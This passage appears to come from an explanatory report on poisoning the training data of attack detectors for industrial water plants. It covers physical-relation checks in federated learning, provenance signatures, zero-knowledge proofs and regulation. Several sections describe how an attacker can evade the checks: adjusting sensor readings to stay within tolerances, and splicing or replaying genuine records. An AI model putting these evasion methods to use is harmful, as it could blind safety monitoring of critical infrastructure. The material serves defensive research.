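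The researchers changed the settings after seeing which attack the first set had missed, so 20 of 35 is probably optimistic for a new plant. They did learn the nine relations from normal data alone, which is much better than fitting rules to the attacks. A fair test would apply the looser settings, unchanged, to a recording that wasn't used to choose them. The study used the December 2015 release of SWaT, and SUTD's *Summary of available datasets* lists releases up to March 2026.

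The preprint also reports that coverage by rows rose from 10% to 82%. Most of that increase comes from the long attack, which fills about 7,180 of the 10,931 attack rows. The nine relations cover about 48% of the remaining attack rows.

A malicious shard can pass even when the checks cover the attack. Attack rows made up a quarter of a malicious shard, so if only 3% of them broke a physical relation, they would add 0.75 percentage points to the shard's failure rate, which might not be enough to reject it.

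Other researchers have covered far more of the attacks with far more rules. Feng and colleagues mined thousands of rules from SWaT's first five normal days and compared them with 38 rules from the plant's design.

| Relations or rules | Number | SWaT attacks covered | Honest rows that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijsse and colleagues, first set | 5 | 12 of 35 | 0.21% |
| Nijsse and colleagues, second set | 9 | 20 of 35 | 0.36% |
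| Feng and colleagues, from the design | 38 | 18 of 36 | 0.51% |
| Feng and colleagues, mined with strict settings | 5,805 | 19 of 36 | 0.03% |
| Feng and colleagues, mined with looser settings | 17,737 | 33 of 36 | 0.12% |

The two studies used different thresholds for counting an attack as covered. Feng and colleagues required only that the share of rows breaking a rule be higher in the attack than in normal data. For the largest set, that threshold is far below the 1% that Nijsse and colleagues required. The largest set still covered 31 attacks with a threshold five times as high, so the difference in thresholds probably explains only part of the gap.

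Many of the mined rules describe how operators and controllers run the plant. Under one rule from WaDi, two other pumps must be off whenever a certain pump is off. This rule flagged 95% of the rows in an attack that no design rule caught, but a plant could break it without violating any law of physics. Such rules need a record that covers all the ways the plant normally runs, and Feng and colleagues warn that a partial record can cause many false alarms. In shared training, a false alarm would exclude a plant whose data were accurate but whose routine had changed.

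Some of the 15 attacks that the nine relations missed may have left little trace in the data. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (2019) lists attacks 4, 14 and 29 as impossible to detect, though it also reports that an earlier detector found attack 29.

### Why the overall score hid the damage

Because the poisoning was targeted, Nijsse and colleagues measured targeted recall, the share of rows from the chosen attacks that the detector flagged. With federated averaging and no physical check, poisoning reduced average targeted recall over the 20 seeds from 0.198 to 0.133. F1 over the whole test record rose slightly, from 0.771 to 0.773.

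The chosen attacks are too small a part of the record to affect the overall score much. Three attacks of 550 seconds each would make up 330 of the 10,931 attack rows. If recall on those rows fell by 12 percentage points, the detector would miss about 40 more rows, and its overall recall would fall by less than half a percentage point. A small change in the number of false alarms could easily cancel out the effect on the overall score.

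The low starting value of 0.198 is also a weakness of the experiment, because it means the detector missed about four fifths of the rows from the chosen attacks even when only the honest clients took part. A better detector's detection rate could fall further, and the physical check might prevent a larger or smaller share of that loss.

The researchers define the damage removed as the share of lost recall that the check restores. With federated averaging and the nine relations, targeted recall recovered to 0.186, so the check restored 0.053 of the 0.065 lost, or 82%. They repeated the test with six other aggregation rules. The table shows the results for replayed attacks. Its last two columns include only the seeds in which poisoning lowered targeted recall by at least one point.

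| Aggregation rule | What the server does | Malicious updates accepted | Seeds counted, of 20 | Recall lost, in points | Damage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | Takes the mean | 100% | 11 | 11.7 | 82% |
| Median | Takes the middle value of each number | 100% | 13 | 6.2 | 68% |
| Norm clipping | Shrinks large updates | 100% | 11 | 8.2 | 92% |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values | 34% | 13 | 7.0 | 77% |
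| FLTrust | Compares updates with one from trusted data | 22% | 5 | 2.2 | 63% |
| FoolsGold | Penalises clients whose updates stay alike | 66% | 8 | 10.6 | 5% |
| Krum | Uses the update closest to its neighbours | 0% | 3 | 8.4 | 29% |

Across the first five rules combined, the check removed 78% of the damage, with a 95% confidence interval of 57 to 97%. This figure excludes FoolsGold and Krum, for which the study found no reliable benefit. Krum accepted no malicious updates, and the researchers attribute its losses to its reliance on a single client per round.

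FLTrust without a physical check lost about as little recall as federated averaging with one. Both FLTrust and the physical check need trusted data, but in this experiment FLTrust used only 5% of the normal record, while learning the relations for the check took 30%. FLTrust's advantage might shrink if the clients were different plants, because updates from honest clients could then differ considerably from the server's. The physical check would not have that problem, provided each plant had its own relations.

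A server would need robust aggregation even with the physical check. Malicious clients that trained on honest data and then altered the update itself all passed the check, because it tests only the data. Flipping the sign of the updates reduced targeted recall by 7.1 points under federated averaging, but FLTrust limited the loss from every attack of this kind to 1.5 points or less.

### An attacker who knows the relations

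The 78% figure already accounts for an adaptive attacker who knows every relation and tolerance. The attacker starts with replayed attack data and looks for rows that fail the checks. The attacker then changes the sensor readings as little as possible to bring the residuals within 95% of their tolerances, leaving the pump and valve states unchanged. This repeats for up to 30 passes, stopping early if fewer than 0.5% of the rows fail.

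| Data set | Relations | Malicious batches that passed before repair | Malicious batches that passed after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, first set | 5 | 24 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| SWaT, second set | 9 | 3 of 60 | 38 of 60 |
| WaDi | 7 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| BATADAL | 10 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Even with nine relations, the check passed almost two thirds of the repaired SWaT batches and all of the BATADAL ones. As with the falsified grid meters, readings pass if they satisfy every tested relation, regardless of their origin.

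Changing the 1% limit would not solve this. At 0.5%, the check would reject one of the honest SWaT shards, and at 2% it would let nearly all the repaired batches through. The allowance could also let in false data that nobody has repaired, and 1% contamination halved the F1 of several detectors in Ozbek and colleagues' tests. Here, however, if three clients filled their full allowance with false rows, those rows would make up only about 0.3% of the total.

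The repair distorts the recorded attack, so the detector learns to accept a pattern that differs from the one the attacker will use later. With nine relations, this distortion alone removed 55% of the damage, and rejecting the batches that the attacker could not repair brought the total to 78%. With five relations, the figures were 48% and 58%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50). The evidence that rejection itself helps therefore depends on the nine relations, which the researchers chose after the first set had missed the long attack.

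The average of 78% probably overstates the protection against a careful attacker. In runs where the check stopped none of the malicious clients, only 19 to 40% of the damage disappeared. The experiment chose the target attacks at random, but an attacker who knows the relations can test a repaired batch before submitting it and choose an attack that passes. Nijsse and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could search directly for the most harmful data within the tolerances, which their experiment did not try.

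However, some of the repaired data would fail a simpler check. In one batch, a flow meter read −62 cubic metres per hour. SWaT cleans a little over one cubic metre per hour, so the reading implied that water was running backwards at more than 50 times the plant's capacity. None of the nine relations limits a reading's range. Adding range limits would take almost no effort and would force the attacker to find a less extreme repair, though the study did not measure how many batches would then fail.

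### Data and plants that the check does not fit

An attacker can also reorder genuine readings. When the researchers cut genuine SWaT, WaDi and BATADAL records into 12 pieces and rearranged them, only the rows at the joins could break a relation. On average, at most 0.36% of rows failed, and the data passed the check. Detecting this attack requires signed records of when each reading was taken.

The relations available depend on what a plant measures. WaDi, which distributes water, does not meter its consumers' demand, so the program found no usable tank balance. It found seven couplings, which covered 3 of 14 attacks. Without a balance, the check also accepted 23.5% of the batches in which the flows were 1.3 times too high. HAI, a testbed with a boiler and a steam turbine, switches its pumps and valves so rarely that the program found no couplings and only three weak balances. The check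 then accepted every batch, including the fabricated ones.

The evidence that the check reduces damage comes only from SWaT. On WaDi, poisoning never lowered targeted recall by a full point, so there was little damage to reduce. On BATADAL, the check excluded none of the adaptive attackers. Before joining, a plant owner can at least learn the relations from a clean record and see which instruments those relations don't cover.

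### Proving that data passed without showing it

Sending readings to the server for checking would give up the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect, but if each plant checked its own data, a malicious one could lie about the result. A zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems by convincing a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Such proofs usually come with a commitment, which ties the prover to particular data while keeping it hidden (*ZKBoost*, 2026).

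Nijsse and colleagues built a small version for SWaT. The client computes a 32-byte code from a batch of 1,024 rows and sends it to the server. Changing any row would change the code, so the client can no longer swap the data. The server then picks 32 rows at random, and the client returns a proof that those rows belong to the batch and that at most one of them breaks a relation. On an ordinary Apple computer, producing the proof took 12 seconds and 3.8 gigabytes of memory. The proof is 806 bytes, and the server can check it in 0.29 seconds.

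Checking 32 rows is less reliable than checking all of them. Honest batches passed 98.5% of the time, so with ten honest clients, at least one would be wrongly excluded in about one round in seven. The proof caught 99.8% of unrepaired replays, but more than a fifth of the rows in those replays broke a relation. If only 5% of the rows broke one, which is still five times the limit, a random sample of 32 would contain at most one such row about half the time.

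Privacy also makes a failure harder to investigate. An ordinary check can show that a pump was on while its flow meter read zero, but a failed proof doesn't show what went wrong. The relations themselves are visible to the server because it needs their numbers, which reveal something about how the plant is built.

A more serious gap is that the check does not verify that the update was computed from the batch that passed. A client can commit to honest readings, prove that they satisfy the relations, and then train on something else. The researchers acknowledge that their check does not stop this, so a malicious client can bypass it. The check can still help when an intruder has corrupted a plant's records without the plant knowing, because the plant's own software would still train on the data it had committed to.

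Proofs of training could close that gap. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove every training step used the committed data and model, and that can combine the steps into one certificate for the whole run. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a design called ZkAudit first proves that a model was trained on committed data, then lets auditors request further calculations on that data. A mass balance could be one of those calculations. Nijsse and colleagues consider that proofs of full neural-network training require too much computation for now, and suggest that the server could instead repeat a few rounds of training, using batches that the clients reveal.

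Some proofs require less computation but establish less. *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025) describes a way for a client to prove how closely its model resembles a benchmark model. This does not show that the training data is sound, because poisoned data can produce a model that looks ordinary, as the aggregation tests showed.

Even a complete proof of training shows only that a client used the data it had committed to, and that data could be false. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that somebody has already authenticated the data, and explicitly excludes attackers who can forge it. *ZKPROV* (2025), a system for language models, proves that a designated authority approved the training data. At a water plant, the authority would need its own reason to trust the tank-level readings before approving them.

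## Provenance records, signatures and official guidance

Copying genuine readings from one hour over those from another can leave every mass balance intact, as Nijsse and colleagues found when they rearranged plant records. Exposing the change requires provenance, the record of where data came from and what was done to it. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partners including CISA and the FBI, recommends keeping this record with hashes, digital signatures and append-only logs.

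### Protecting one reading

At 14:03:07 the water in the example tank is 642 mm deep. Suppose the plant takes one level reading per second and numbers the readings from zero, starting at midnight. The record of this reading is then "level, 14:03:07, number 50,587, 642 mm".

A cryptographic hash function turns that record, or a file of any size, into a short code. Changing 642 to 643 in the record produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same code. An analyst can confirm that a file has not changed since export by recalculating its hash and comparing it with the code noted at the time. This check fails if an intruder can replace both the file and the code, so the plant has to keep the code somewhere else.

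A digital signature also identifies the signer. The device signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. MITRE's *Communication Authenticity* (2020), an entry in a catalogue of defences for industrial systems, also accepts message authentication codes. These need less computation, but the same secret key creates and checks them. They can work between a controller and a historian, but they are a poor choice for a training archive because anyone able to check a reading could also forge one.

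In an append-only log, users can add entries but not change or remove old ones. One way to enforce this is to store the previous entry's hash in each entry. If somebody changes reading 50,587 to 700 mm, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, and updating that stored hash causes a mismatch in the entry after that. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every later entry. To make this detectable, the plant can send the latest hash, which covers all 86,400 of the day's level readings, to an outside party each night.

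| Protection | What it establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash kept elsewhere | Nobody has changed the 642 since the hash was calculated. | Anything that happened earlier |
| Signature | The holder of the key signed 642. | A thief may hold the key. |
| Signed time | The signing device's clock showed 14:03:07. | The clock may be wrong. |
| Signed sequence number | The reading belongs between 50,586 and 50,588. | The time of the reading |
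| Append-only log | The entry is the same as when the outside party last received a hash. | The value may have been false on entry. |

None of this proves that the water was 642 mm deep. If foam returned the echo too early, the plant would still produce a valid signature for the wrong level.

### Where signing has to start

A signature protects a reading only after it is signed. The transmitter on the example tank sends the level as a current of 12.56 milliamperes, which cannot carry a signature, so the controller is the first device that could sign the reading. A digital transmitter could sign it before sending it to the controller.

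| Where the plant signs | Tampering that the signature exposes | Errors that receive a valid signature |
|---|---|---|
| Digital transmitter | Changes on the link to the controller and everywhere after it | Foam, drift and tampering with the instrument |
| Controller | Changes in the supervisory system, historian and exported file | All of those, plus a false current or a wrong scaling constant |
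| Historian | Changes to stored readings and the exported file | All of those, plus false values sent over the plant network |
| Export | Changes to the exported file | Everything that went wrong before export |

Signing data at export is the easiest option, and it would protect a file on a contractor's laptop. But if an intruder had already edited readings in the historian, the export script would sign the edited readings.

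### Replayed and spliced readings

Suppose the example tank's level is again cycling between 500 and 800 mm every 20 minutes. An attacker could erase an incident that occurred between 14:00 and 14:20 by pasting in the cycle recorded between 02:00 and 02:20. If the level was at 500 mm before and after the incident, the balance holds in every row, including at both joins.

Signed sequence numbers expose the copy immediately. The numbers run up to 50,399, drop to 7,200, continue to 8,399 and then jump to 51,600. The copied rows also have signed times from the middle of the night. The attacker cannot correct either without invalidating the signatures. Deleting the 1,200 rows instead would leave a gap in the numbering.

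Signed times and message numbers reveal different kinds of tampering. If somebody set a clock back, the message numbers would still rise. If an intruder held back 20 minutes of genuine messages and then delivered them in order, the numbers would look normal but the signed times would be 20 minutes behind. Signed times can also reveal that a script has shifted the level column by 30 seconds relative to the flows, provided the export keeps each reading's original time.

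Replay is harder to detect when it happens before signing. If an attacker feeds a recorded current into the controller's level input, the controller gives the old readings new timestamps and sequence numbers and signs them. The residual of a mass balance could reveal the mismatch if the replayed level falls while genuine flow readings show the tank filling.

The labels need the same protection as the sensor readings, because somebody could change an attack's end time in the event log without invalidating the signature on any reading.

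### Which official measures suit a historian

NSA and its partners cover three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and drift. Much of their supply-chain advice concerns data collected from the web. For example, an attacker can spend as little as $60 to buy expired web addresses that a public list of images still points to, and replace the images. This attack does not apply to a plant's data historian, but a company that downloads a public data set such as SWaT should check that it has the original file.

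The agencies' advice on storage suits a plant better. They recommend verifying and signing a data set on arrival, keeping it in a signed append-only database where feasible, and checking the database's certificate at every training run. If that check fails, they advise stopping the training and auditing the whole database. Some of their other measures could harm a model trained on plant data.

| Recommended measure | Fit with a plant historian |
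|---|---|
| Sign data on arrival and check it before training | Good. This exposes any later edit. |
| Have each person sign the revisions they make | Good. An analyst can see who changed what. |
| Remove statistically unusual points | Risky. Start-ups and leaks are unusual too, and careful poison may look ordinary. |
| Remove duplicate records | Risky. A steady plant produces many similar rows. But a long stretch of noisy readings that repeats exactly suggests a replay. |
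| Add more clean data | Useful for models based on averages, but much less so for a nearest-neighbour detector. |
| Combine several models | Weak if all of them learn from the same falsified sensor. |

The advice on telling drift from poisoning is the least suitable for plants. The agencies consider gradual changes more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. But in Kravchik and Rubinstein's experiments, the attackers deliberately poisoned the data gradually, and one of the agencies' own examples of drift, a column that switches from miles to kilometres, is abrupt. A signed maintenance record would be better evidence than the speed of the change. If the level reading jumps by 15 mm on the day a technician signed for a new transmitter, the new transmitter is the likely explanation, and an engineer can check it.

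### Removing data by source

Provenance records can also help to find poisoned data that has a valid signature. In 2018, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues at IBM proposed a way to do this in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*. They imagined a regulator that trains a model on readings from sensors at factories. A factory manager could release a harmful chemical beside a sensor when the city's air was expected to be good. The model would then learn to treat the chemical as harmless, even though the sensor had measured and signed everything correctly.

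The defence works on groups of records from the same source:

1. Divide the untrusted records by source, such as sensor or factory.
2. Train one model on all the records and another without the group under suspicion.
3. Compare the two models on trusted test data.
4. Remove the group if leaving it out improves performance by more than a threshold.

The researchers set the threshold by measuring the effect of leaving out clean data in 20 trials. They removed a group if its effect exceeded the average by more than one standard deviation. If the clean-data effects followed a normal distribution, about 16% of clean groups would cross the threshold, so a plant with many sources might want a stricter one.

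Baracaldo and colleagues tested the method on support vector machines, a type of classifier, with simulated devices. In one test, ten honest devices supplied 1,000 records and two compromised ones supplied 200. The defence helped only with at least 100 trusted records. With 380, the resulting model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on the honest records. In another test, with 300 trusted records, the defence still helped when seven of the ten devices were compromised.

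The researchers also designed a version for cases with no trusted data. It sets aside part of each group for testing, and ignores a group's own test records when judging that group. On images of handwritten digits, this version helped when less than 25% of the data was poisoned. The paper is inconsistent about the result at 25%.

Without trusted data, one compromised device can keep another from being detected. In a simulation, false records from devices A and B moved a classifier's boundary from 0 to 4.54. When the method left out A's records to test A, the boundary moved back towards its correct position. But B's false test records then counted as errors, and measured accuracy fell from 89% to 78%, so A appeared uncompromised. The method could still detect B, so the researchers suggest rechecking the other devices after each detection. With 51 sources, that could mean training about 2,600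 models instead of 51.

Applying this to a plant would take some adaptation. Each simulated device supplied complete records, but each SWaT sensor supplies only one column, so removing a sensor's data would remove one of the model's inputs. A plant could instead group rows by site, controller software version or export script. The comparison would also need suitable test events, because an overall score can miss targeted poisoning. In Nijsse and colleagues' experiment, such poisoning slightly raised the overall F1, so a filter based on that score might have kept the poisoned data.

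The method depends on provenance that the attacker cannot change. If the attacker in the first test could forge device names and spread the 200 poisoned records evenly over all 12 devices, each group would contain about 17 of them. Removing any one group would then leave more than 90% of the poisoned records in place.

### Why plants rarely sign their readings

Secure versions of common industrial protocols have existed since the early 2000s, but many plants still do not use them. CISA interviewed plant operators to find out why, and in February 2026 it published guidance based on their answers. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, operators said that upgrading a component could cost as much as the original. They also feared that an expired certificate would cause devices to drop critical safety messages. A plant can sign messages and leave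 them readable, but many operators assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to trace.

Signing speed is another concern, since some protection messages in electrical substations must arrive within 3 milliseconds. It matters less for training data because a controller can send the live value immediately and sign a copy for the archive a moment later.

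Storage can be a problem if a plant signs every reading separately. NSA and its partners recommend signatures that can withstand quantum computers, and the smallest signature in one of the standards they cite takes 2,420 bytes. Signing 51 readings a second would add about 10.7 gigabytes a day. Signing one hash of each minute's readings would add only 3.5 megabytes a day, but an intruder would have up to a minute to alter a reading before the plant signed it.

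A plant can add a gateway that signs data for old devices that cannot sign it themselves, but the link between the device and the gateway remains unprotected. Gateways can also invalidate earlier signatures. If a gateway converts a depth of 642 mm to 0.642 m, the signature no longer matches the message, even though the depth is the same. The gateway can forward the original message alongside the converted one, or it can check the old signature and sign the new value itself, which requires the analyst to trust the gateway.

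Historian compression causes a similar problem. If exception reporting keeps one level reading every 24 seconds, 23 of every 24 sequence numbers are missing, and an analyst cannot tell whether the software discarded a reading or an intruder deleted it. The collecting software could number the readings it keeps in a second, unbroken series and sign them.

Averages and corrections need new entries because the original signatures do not cover them. The entry for a one-minute mean can identify the 60 original readings and the script, so that anyone can repeat the calculation. Suppose a technician discovers that the controller was set up for a 1,000 mm tank. The technician multiplies its readings by 1.2, which turns 535 mm back into 642 mm, and signs the correction. The original readings stay in the log. A dishonest technician could also sign a false correction, but the log would record whose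 key signed it, and an analyst could undo it.

### Later guidance and the EU AI Act

In December 2025, CISA and its partners issued guidance on AI in industrial plants, which refers readers to the May document for more on protecting data and adds advice about the connection to the plant. The agencies prefer systems that push data out of the control network, with one-way transfers and audited staging areas when data must reach the business network. An intruder who alters the exported copy then can't use that connection to reach the originals. The agencies also warn that collecting operational data in one place can help an attacker plan a more targeted attack, a risk that signatures do not reduce. The guidance is voluntary.

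Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. It also requires them to manage how they collect, label, clean and combine data. Article 15 requires suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Neither article prescribes signatures or mass balances.

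These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. The regulation set two new dates, and critical infrastructure is among the areas with the earlier one, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains.

| Industrial system | Position under Articles 10 and 15 | Date |
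|---|---|---|
| Safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | The articles apply. | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment, that need third-party assessment | The articles apply, unless product law already gives equivalent protection. | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components of machinery | The articles do not apply directly, but the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules. | By 2 August 2028 |

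High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which could affect publicly owned water utilities.

Many plant models may fall outside these rules. The amended definition of a safety component covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and those whose failure would endanger them. A model that shuts off a pump before a chemical tank overflows would probably qualify, but one that only schedules pump repairs to save money probably would not, unless its failure could endanger someone. A recital in the 2024 Act also excludes critical-infrastructure components used solely for cybersecurity. There might therefore be no legal requirement that a detector used only to find intruders resist poisoning,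 although most of the poisoning experiments on plant data targeted attack detectors.
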